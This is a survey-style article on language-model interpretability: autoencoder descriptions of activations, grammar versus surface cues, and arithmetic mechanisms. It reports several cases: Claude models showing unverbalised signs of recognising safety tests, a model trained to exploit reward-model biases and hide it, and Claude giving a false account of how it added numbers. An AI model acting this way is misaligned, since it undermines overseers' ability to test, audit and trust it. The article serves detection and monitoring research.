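3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where h was recorded, reads z without seeing h or the original text. A learned map turns its last activation into a guess, AR(z).
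4. The distance between h and the guess is the error on which both models train.

The loss is the average squared error over many activations and descriptions:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. It gets a higher reward when the reconstructor can use its description to rebuild the activation more accurately.

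This loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became nonsense while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be processing at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

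They report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Training on summaries gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

The most convincing case comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote in it, and seemed to focus on the user's first language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such examples. A probe would not have helped, because no one had thought to look for the user's native language.

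Editing a description can also produce a steering vector. The researchers reconstruct activations from the original and edited descriptions, then add the difference to the model's activation. In one test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random vector did. In another test, an edit changed Claude's planned rhyme word only about half the time. The reward experiment was also fragile and did not replicate through Claude's public interface.

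### Unspoken signs of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model was being evaluated. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, no transcript mentioned a test in its visible text. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

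There is no ground truth to check these readings against, so the researchers tested whether they change in the expected direction. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, although some differences were within noise. Adding a steering vector for "this is a test" raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The steering result mainly shows that the verbalizer can read a vector the researchers added themselves. The rewritten prompts are better evidence, but the verbalizer is a capable language model and might itself infer from traces of an exam question that the text comes from a test. The rates also aren't probabilities, since on a blackmail scenario the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number that openly mentioned a test, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

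### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

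The loss helps explain why these false claims persist. A description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which brings the reconstructor's guess closer to h. Deleting false but related claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. A reader can catch an invented chronicle by checking the text, but cannot check claims about the model's own processing that way.

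In an auditing experiment, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its descriptions may reflect what that model had learned about the biases, as well as what was in the activation. Verbalizers trained on a later layer described individual biases but not their common cause.

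The method needs far more computation than a linear probe, which takes only one dot product per token, and this limits how widely it can be used. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

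Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into components and explain how these produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

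One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved, and the answer often depends on what the model represented at the time.

The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model's written output does not reveal, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models process information and generalise. Lindsey thinks it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because models' written reasoning may come to reveal less.

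## Do language models use grammatical structure or the surface pattern of a sentence?

Language models use both. They carry information between grammatically related words, even when other words come between them, and they partly reuse the same components for different grammatical constructions. But their answers also depend on a prompt's form, its word order and how plausible its content is, and these cues can outweigh the grammar when they conflict with it.

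Knowing whether a model uses grammatical structure or surface patterns helps predict which inputs it will fail on. A model that uses structure should handle unfamiliar words in a familiar construction, while one that relies on a surface pattern may fail when the pattern changes, even if the meaning stays the same.

### Two meanings of syntax

"Syntax" can mean the flat sequence of parts of speech in a sentence, or the nested structure that determines which words belong together. In "Ann saw the man with the telescope", the flat sequence is proper noun, verb, determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun. The nested structure could be either of these:

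Ann [saw [the man] [with the telescope]]

Ann [saw [the man [with the telescope]]]

Ann has the telescope in the first reading and the man has it in the second. The sequence of parts of speech is the same in both, so it cannot show which reading is right.

A syntactic template is a frequent sequence of parts of speech. It is a surface pattern, because a model can recognise it without working out which words belong together. In a study of templates, "the model relies on syntax" can therefore mean that the model relies on surface patterns, which is nearly the opposite of what the phrase means in a study of nested structure.

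### Templates as a cue to the topic

If questions about geography often share one template and questions about food another, a model could use the template to guess the topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this with five kinds of prompt. Exact prompts repeat the wording from training. Synonym and antonym prompts replace words with others of similar or opposite meaning, and disfluent prompts use random words with the same parts of speech. Paraphrases keep the meaning but change the template.

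The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in, had its own template. They then asked for the same facts using a template from another domain, such as the one for musical genres. The table shows an example of each of the five kinds of prompt and the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

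| Prompt | Illustration | Usual template | Template from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 shows that the model had come to depend on the form of the prompt. Models with one billion and seven billion parameters showed similar falls, so using a larger model did not remove the problem.

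The experiment doesn't show whether a model would follow the template over a clearly stated question. Shaib and colleagues worded all the training prompts neutrally to avoid giving clues, for example as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so apart from the name, only the form of the prompt indicated which fact was wanted. When one fine-tuned model received Catalonia in a template for saying what kind of thing something is, it answered "province". The scoring counted this as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain", but nothing in the prompt indicated that a country was wanted.

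The parts of speech alone also cannot explain the results. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is the paper's best-known example because a model still answered "France", but the 13B model got only 13% of such disfluent prompts right. Shaib and colleagues list high accuracy on both antonym and disfluent prompts as a sign that a model relies on a template, but accuracy was high only on the antonym prompts. Some antonym prompts also stayed close to the original meaning. One described a place as perceived "to lack a superficial detachment" from its country, which is nearly a double negative.

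### Models that nobody trained for the test

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates. For synonym prompts about the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 with familiar templates to 0.48 with others, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 0.33. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o did better on antonym and disfluent prompts (0.89 for both) than on synonym prompts (0.44), even with familiar templates.

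These results are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. OLMo-2 is the only model tested that is known to have trained on these tasks. For each input, the researchers classed a template as familiar if the model had answered its exact version correctly. A model that succeeds with one wording will probably succeed with close synonyms too, so choosing templates this way would cause some of the drop in any model. Many of the scores for Llama and GPT-4o-mini are multiples of a sixth, an eighth or a ninth, which suggests that they were calculated from few cases.

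A model that strongly associates "Paris" with "France" may answer "France" to a nonsensical question without using the template. Such memorised name pairs could explain the Paris example and some of the 40% that the fine-tuned model still got right, but not the fall from 94%, because the names were the same in both conditions.

Name pairs matter less in the FlanV2 tests, which ask for labels such as "positive", but a model could have memorised labelled examples. Shaib and colleagues use memorisation to explain why Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on the sentence-pair test hardly changed with the template. However, Llama scored 0.84 on synonyms and only 0.53 on antonyms, and a model that had memorised the answers should do well on both. Llama may instead have followed the instructions regardless of template.

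The findings matter for safety because a model that partly relies on the form of a request may not refuse harmful requests consistently.

### Plausibility and deep nesting

Centre-embedded sentences put one clause inside another, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed". A reader has to connect "meowed" with "cat", although "dog" is closer. A sentence with two inner clauses is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", in which the truck hit the car and the car bumped the bicycle.

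Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 such sentences with one to six inner clauses and 9,720 questions about them. Half the sentences were plausible. In the other half, an algorithm gave each noun the typical action of another noun, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The nesting is the same in both halves, so the test measures reliance on world knowledge rather than on templates. The implausible sentences are also misleading, because mailmen usually deliver mail but in this example the waiter does.

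Three models from early 2025 answered about 80% of questions correctly when the sentence had one inner clause, and between 24% and 52% when it had six. On average, they were barely more accurate on plausible sentences than on implausible ones with one inner clause, but over nine percentage points more accurate with six. This gap varied widely by type of question. For "What did X do?", accuracy was 78.8% on plausible sentences and 51.2% on implausible ones. For questions about the consequences of an action, accuracy was lower on plausible sentences (14.8%) than on implausible ones (20.4%), perhaps because the models relied on familiar associations instead of following the chain of events in the sentence.

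Madhusudan and colleagues also tested the models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on sentences with six inner clauses. Easy questions are about who did what, and hard ones are about chains of events.

| Questions | Reasoning | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Off | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| Easy | On | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Hard | Off | 18.0% | 15.6% |
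| Hard | On | 58.8% | 60.8% |

On easy questions, reasoning in writing reduced Claude's gap from 38 points to less than three. Claude could therefore recover most of the structure when it worked through the sentence, so the earlier gap seems to reflect a limit on what it did in a single pass. The other two models gained more on plausible sentences. Newer models may do much better on the whole test.

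A pilot with 24 people found no consistent advantage for plausible sentences. The pilot used only eight sentences, and each person saw just one, so it provides little evidence about whether people and models differ.

### Word order in Chinese

The Chinese word *ziji*, roughly "self", gives a similar test of word order. In a sentence such as "Jack knows that Mary trusts *ziji*", it can refer to Jack or Mary, but other words can rule one of them out. It must refer to Mary if the verb means "reflect on", because people can only reflect on their own conduct in this sense, and it normally refers to Jack if the verb means "flatter".

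*Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (Yang, 2025) tested 21 models on 240 constructed sentences and 320 natural ones. On the constructed sentences with a single correct reading, people averaged 95.5% accuracy and the best model 71.5%. The largest Chinese GPT-2 model was always correct when the verb required the nearer noun and never correct when it required the farther one. A Chinese BERT model did almost the reverse, with 5% accuracy for the nearer noun and 100% for the farther one. Both models seem to have chosen by the noun's position and ignored the verb.

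These models combined a preference for one position with information about whether a noun is animate. *Ziji* cannot refer to a letter or a book, and when the nearer noun was an object like these, the same GPT-2 model chose the farther noun every time. BERT-type models also generally remained accurate when Yang swapped the positions of the person and the object.

GPT-4o averaged 68.5% on the constructed sentences and 99% on the natural ones. Yang asked it to choose a sentence, but scored most of the other models by the probabilities they assigned. GPT-4o's choices changed with the order of the options, and it may have seen the natural sentences in training, so its results do not show whether it follows the grammar.

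### Shared units for agreement

Most of the evidence that language models use grammatical structure comes from looking inside them. Subject-verb agreement is a useful case because it often depends on how phrases are nested. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used the BLiMP benchmark, which has 1,000 pairs of sentences for each phenomenon. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. A unit here is a single number in the residual stream at one layer. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose size differed most consistently between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

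The researchers selected units separately using two halves of the sentences, and the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with about 1% by chance. They then set the selected units to zero and tested the models on the half not used for selection. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, against 1.68 for random units. The effect differed greatly between models, with a fall of 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B but only 0.76 in DeepSeek LLM 7B. The selected units therefore affect accuracy in some of the models, but the evidence that they do so in DeepSeek is weak.

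Three kinds of agreement used overlapping units: agreement between a subject and its verb, between a determiner and its noun ("these books"), and between a word such as "herself" and the person it refers to. Phenomena from different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while agreement phenomena shared 6% to 8% with other phenomena. No unit was among the selected 1% for all 67 phenomena, so the study found no general grammar module.

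Some of the overlap may come from units that respond to unexpected words. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement. The removal test also covered each phenomenon's own units, so it did not test whether removing only the shared units would impair several kinds of agreement at once.

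Because the search looked at single coordinates of the residual stream, it could also miss a mechanism spread across many of them.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared Gemma's units for subject-verb agreement across 57 languages. Languages with more similar grammar shared more units. In the full set of 90 languages from which the 57 were drawn, the overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. We would expect this pattern if the model reused grammatical processing where languages allow it. But closely related languages also share many words and word endings, which could produce some of the overlap.

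### A representation shared across constructions

Filler-gap sentences test more directly whether models reuse structure. In "I know who the man liked", the filler "who" is the object of "liked", so there is a gap after the verb and the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" has no filler and needs an object, such as "him". Both end with the same three words, so a model must carry information forward from "who" or "that" to predict what comes next.

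*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) examined seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The constructions included embedded questions, direct questions ("Who did the man like?"), relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

They used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in the activations that carried the difference between sentences with and without a gap. They then performed interchange interventions along that direction in a construction left out of the fitting. The base sentence had no gap and the source sentence did. To measure the effect, they used

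ODDS = log [p(base token) / p(source token)] before the swap + log [p(source token) / p(base token)] after it

Suppose a model gives "him" a probability of 0.30 and a full stop 0.10 before the swap, then 0.05 and 0.30 after it. The score is log 3 + log 6 ≈ 2.9. It would be zero if the swap changed neither probability.

In single-clause sentences, the learned directions transferred much better to the held-out constructions than to two controls at every position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had the same possible next tokens but no filler, so a general increase in the probability of a full stop cannot explain the transfer. Pythia therefore represents something that the constructions have in common, even though their word sequences differ.

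The shared representation is only partly structural. It transferred better when both sentences were about a person ("who") or both about a thing ("what"), although whether a sentence is about a person or a thing should not affect where the gap is. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also transferred poorly to the middle of two-clause sentences, but transfer recovered by the final verb. Transfer was generally stronger from common constructions to rare ones than the reverse. Two constructions were exceptions, which Boguraev and colleagues attributed to the constructions' unusual grammar after seeing the results.

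### Which components carry the information

In a follow-up, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for the components that write this information into the residual stream. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's whole output with its output on another sentence. This method involves no training, so it cannot overfit to a set of examples.

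In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, three attention heads carried out much of the computation across the seven constructions, two in the eighth layer and one in the tenth. Early layers processed the filler, and these heads then moved the information to the final verb. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a mechanism shared across constructions.

The same study weakens some of the earlier evidence. When Kumon and Yanaka tested distributed alignment search on sentences with entirely new vocabulary and a different template, the learned directions worked much less well. The directions had apparently captured features of the training sentences as well as the grammar. Activation patching gave consistent results on both sets of sentences, which still supports a shared mechanism, but it is less certain how well a single direction transfers.

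Not every grammatical rule had a shared mechanism. Words such as "any" and "ever" usually need a context such as "no", "if" or a question, and the model components that mattered for this rule varied across eight such contexts. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that this is because the rule depends on both meaning and structure, which each context combines differently.

The mechanism develops earlier for constructions that appear more often. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as sentences such as "Who the man liked was…". In Pythia 1B, the residual-stream scores for embedded questions were near their final level by training step 4,000, while the scores for the rarer construction were still below their final level at step 10,000.

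Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found similar gradual development in a small model trained on about 100 million words, chosen to resemble what a child might hear or read by age 12. They tested transfer between questions and sentences such as "This robot, the student made". Strong effects appeared only after about 50 million tokens, and transfer remained stronger within a construction than between constructions.

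They had also predicted from the earlier work on frequency that directions learned from common questions would transfer better to the rarer construction than the reverse. At 100 million tokens, directions learned from the rarer construction instead transferred better, scoring 7.82 compared with 6.21, but the difference disappeared with further training. A construction's frequency therefore helps predict when a model learns it, but not yet how its representation will transfer.

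### Word forms and grammar by layer

Probes can identify word forms at almost every layer of a model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models in six languages to identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear probes usually identified the dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first few layers, but were less accurate in later layers. In English and most of the other languages, they identified inflection with at least 90% accuracy at every layer.

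We can learn little about nested structure from these results. An ending such as "-ed" often reveals the inflection, so a probe may need only the word itself. The probes for dictionary forms could also have memorised the words, since they did about as well when Li and Subramani gave each word an arbitrary label, but the probes for inflection did much better on the real labels than on arbitrary ones.

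Older probing studies suggested that BERT and GPT-2 represent relations between words in their middle layers. The patching results are consistent with this, since the three heads that connect a filler to its verb are in the middle of Pythia 1B. The patching evidence is causal, but it covers only one kind of grammatical relation, and models with more layers connected the filler to its verb earlier.

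### How both can be true of one model

The two sets of evidence are compatible partly because they concern different decisions. A model can use the form of a prompt to guess what kind of answer it requires, and most of the drop in the OLMo-2 experiment concerns this decision. The model can also use nested structure to work out who did what, as in agreement and filler-gap sentences.

Structure and surface cues can also compete to determine a single answer, because each possible answer's score combines contributions from many components. Suppose structure adds 2 to the correct noun's score, and world knowledge adds 1.5 to the more plausible noun's score. The correct noun wins by 3.5 to 0 in a plausible sentence and by 2 to 1.5 in an implausible one. If deeper nesting reduces structure's contribution to 1, the correct noun still wins in the plausible sentence, by 2.5 to 0, but loses in the implausible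 one, by 1.5 to 1. The plausibility gap would then grow with depth, as it did in the centre-embedding test.

The design of a test determines which influence it shows. BLiMP counts an answer as correct if the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability by any margin, and the sentences in each pair share most other cues, so a weak structural signal is enough to pass. In the centre-embedding test, plausibility and structure favour different answers, so the same weak signal may not be enough.

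This account is a hypothesis, since none of these studies measured the separate contributions on the same sentences. The closest evidence comes from a further experiment, in which Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the outputs of the three heads in Pythia 1B by up to 1.5. Accuracy rose or stayed the same on nearly all the BLiMP tests of filler-gap sentences, and rose for agreement across intervening phrases. It also rose on HANS, a test designed to expose surface heuristics, such as inferring "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". Strengthening components that carry structure made the model less likely to make errors based on surface patterns, as we would expect if structure and surface patterns both contribute to the same output.

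*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, argues that models have reusable mechanisms for some grammatical behaviour, but that these mechanisms depend on frequency and are only partly understood. A shared mechanism therefore makes a model more likely to succeed on a new construction, but doesn't guarantee it. Errors are most likely when the construction is rare or deeply nested and a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer.

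## Do models work out answers by a procedure or by a collection of shortcuts?

Language models do both, often on the same question. When researchers trace how a model reached an answer, they sometimes find intermediate results that the model computed and then used, such as the state a city is in. They also find many heuristics, narrow rules that each work for only some inputs. Researchers can rarely predict whether a procedure or heuristics will decide a particular answer.

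Arithmetic is the most studied case because every problem has one right answer and a known procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying. A model that follows a procedure should succeed on pairs of numbers it has never seen together, while one that combines heuristics may fail wherever those heuristics are weak.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) began the debate with *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", then replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, where feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer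 correctly.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. To see how such rules can combine, suppose three neurons fire on "226 − 68 =". The first adds 1 to the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, the second to those from 140 to 160, and the third to those ending in 8. Then 158 scores 3 and every other number scores at most 2, although no single rule picks out 158.

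Nikankin and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of heuristic, and 91% fitted at least one type. They had defined the types after looking at the neurons, so this figure depends partly on their choice of types. Their experiments with switching neurons off are better evidence. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several types that applied to the same problem did much more damage than switching off the same number from types that did not apply.

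The heuristics also developed gradually. At earlier checkpoints of Pythia, the neurons that kept their role until the end of training already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution, and there was no sign of a different early mechanism.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They add that all four models read a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time could use a column method, so the conclusion might not hold for it.

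### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, together with Llama 3.1 8B, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 approximately follow a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

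C is a matrix fitted by regression. The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each cosine-sine pair places the number at a position on a circle that it returns to every T. For instance, the circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit, and the circle with T = 2 encodes whether the number is even.

Adding on a circle means rotating, as when a clock hand moves forward 5 hours from 9 to 2. To add 36 and 59 with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The total is 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180, where the numbers ending in 5 lie. With T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum, 342 degrees, is the position of 95. The T = 100 circle would be enough here if it were exact, but its neighbouring numbers are so close together that a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for another. On the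 T = 10 circle, the angle between neighbours is ten times as large.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one problem and replaced the activation at the first number with that of another number. In GPT-J, inserting the whole activation raised the score of the new correct answer by up to 8.34, and inserting only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21. A simpler summary of the activation with the same number of components, based on the directions of greatest variation, raised it by up to 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by up to 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result does not come from fitting a very flexible curve. The simpler summary worked better than the helix on some other tasks, namely integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a short equation.

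In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the rotation itself. They suspect that the blocks use identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

but they infer this from what goes into the blocks and what comes out. Small transformers trained on modular addition can reach the same result by at least two different algorithms. An exact rotation would also get every problem right, while GPT-J solved 80.5% of the problems, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

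The two studies partly describe the same thing in different terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall periodically as the sum changes, with the same periods as the helix. A neuron whose input repeats every time the sum increases by ten fires for sums with certain last digits, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. The helix account adds that many such neurons share a regular code for numbers. There is good evidence for this code, at least for addition, but much weaker evidence that the models manipulate it by an exact rule.

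### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, answers the same sum, "36+59=". They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, made up of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated which features influenced which others on a single prompt, and tested the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

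Claude computed the size of the sum and its last digit along separate paths:

| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| The number to add | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Both numbers | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The values in the middle column are rough labels, since each of these features responds to a range of numbers. It takes both paths to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest, 85, is seven away. If the model adds this way, a poor estimate of the sum should produce errors of exactly ten. An estimate of 89, for example, would lead to 85.

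When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but Claude had used a different one. Models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations in their training text, and they learn to do arithmetic separately, so we can't tell from a model's own account whether it used a procedure.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is an entry in a memorised addition table, but the model also uses it where no sum is written out. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 had to end at minute 45. It was also active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year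 changed from 1995 to 1998. The model was reusing a memorised fact in other calculations, which makes the distinction between a heuristic and a procedure less clear.

### Pitting explanations against each other

Arithmetic studies usually test one explanation at a time, but Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations of the same answers in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

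The obvious procedure is to convert both quantities to one unit. With r₁ and r₂ for the numbers, s₁ and s₂ for the sizes of the units in metres, and logarithms to base 10, the right answer depends on the sign of

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero.

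For each explanation, Sasaki and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted how strongly a model preferred the first quantity, using only the information the explanation allows. They then scored the regressions on new comparisons. The table shows some results for the base version of Qwen3 4B on metric lengths. Close comparisons have a margin within 0.2 of zero, so the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

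| Information in the regression | R², all comparisons | R², close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

In most close comparisons of length, the number and the unit favour different answers. For example, 110 centimetres has the larger number, but 1.2 metres has the larger unit. The model's preference in close comparisons depended mainly on these two cues and hardly at all on the actual lengths. Even in more flexible regressions, the cues still predicted its preference better than the lengths did.

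Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to look for subspaces that carried the variables of each explanation. Swapping the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units changed answers as expected more often than swapping the two lengths in a common unit. This is weaker evidence for heuristics than the regressions are, because an exact procedure could use the same subspaces. A model that added the two exact differences would always be right, since their sum is the margin.

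The paper warns against this kind of overreading. Its methods rank the candidate explanations but don't identify the mechanism, and one model may use both heuristics and exact computation.

### Intermediate results

Two-step recall gives clearer evidence that a model can compute an intermediate result and use it. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could infer Texas and then recall its capital, Austin. It could also skip the first step if Dallas and Austin appeared together often enough in its training data.

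Lindsey and colleagues found both a multi-step procedure and a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", while a shortcut operated alongside these steps. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which an association between Dallas and Austin can't explain. Features for places that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, so the step from state to capital may be partly specific to US states.

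Line breaking requires a longer chain of intermediate results. Many documents break lines at a fixed width, so a model predicting such text has to decide whether the next word still fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the line is 42 characters long and the limit is 50, so the model can add "tin" to the line but has to start a new one for "aluminum".

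The model needs the number of characters so far, the usual line width and the length of the next word, but it receives only tokens. After two layers, the average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Despite the curve, a linear probe can read the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985).

The curve makes it possible to compare two counts. In a simplified version with one circle, let the angle θ_i stand for i characters so far and θ_k for a line width of k. An attention head can rotate the first point by a fixed angle ε. Its dot product with the second point is then

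cos(θ_k − θ_i − ε)

The dot product is largest when the line of text is a fixed number of characters from its end, whatever its width. If counts lay on a straight line, the dot product would only multiply them, so it would not peak at a fixed distance from the end. The first head described gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different rotations.

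Late layers represent the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. A boundary calculated from average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly worsened the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt the counting. Still, this is the best example here of structured computation, because the same operations work for many line widths and words. The researchers suggest the mechanism may be so clear because the model does the task so well.

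### Planning a rhyme

In an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

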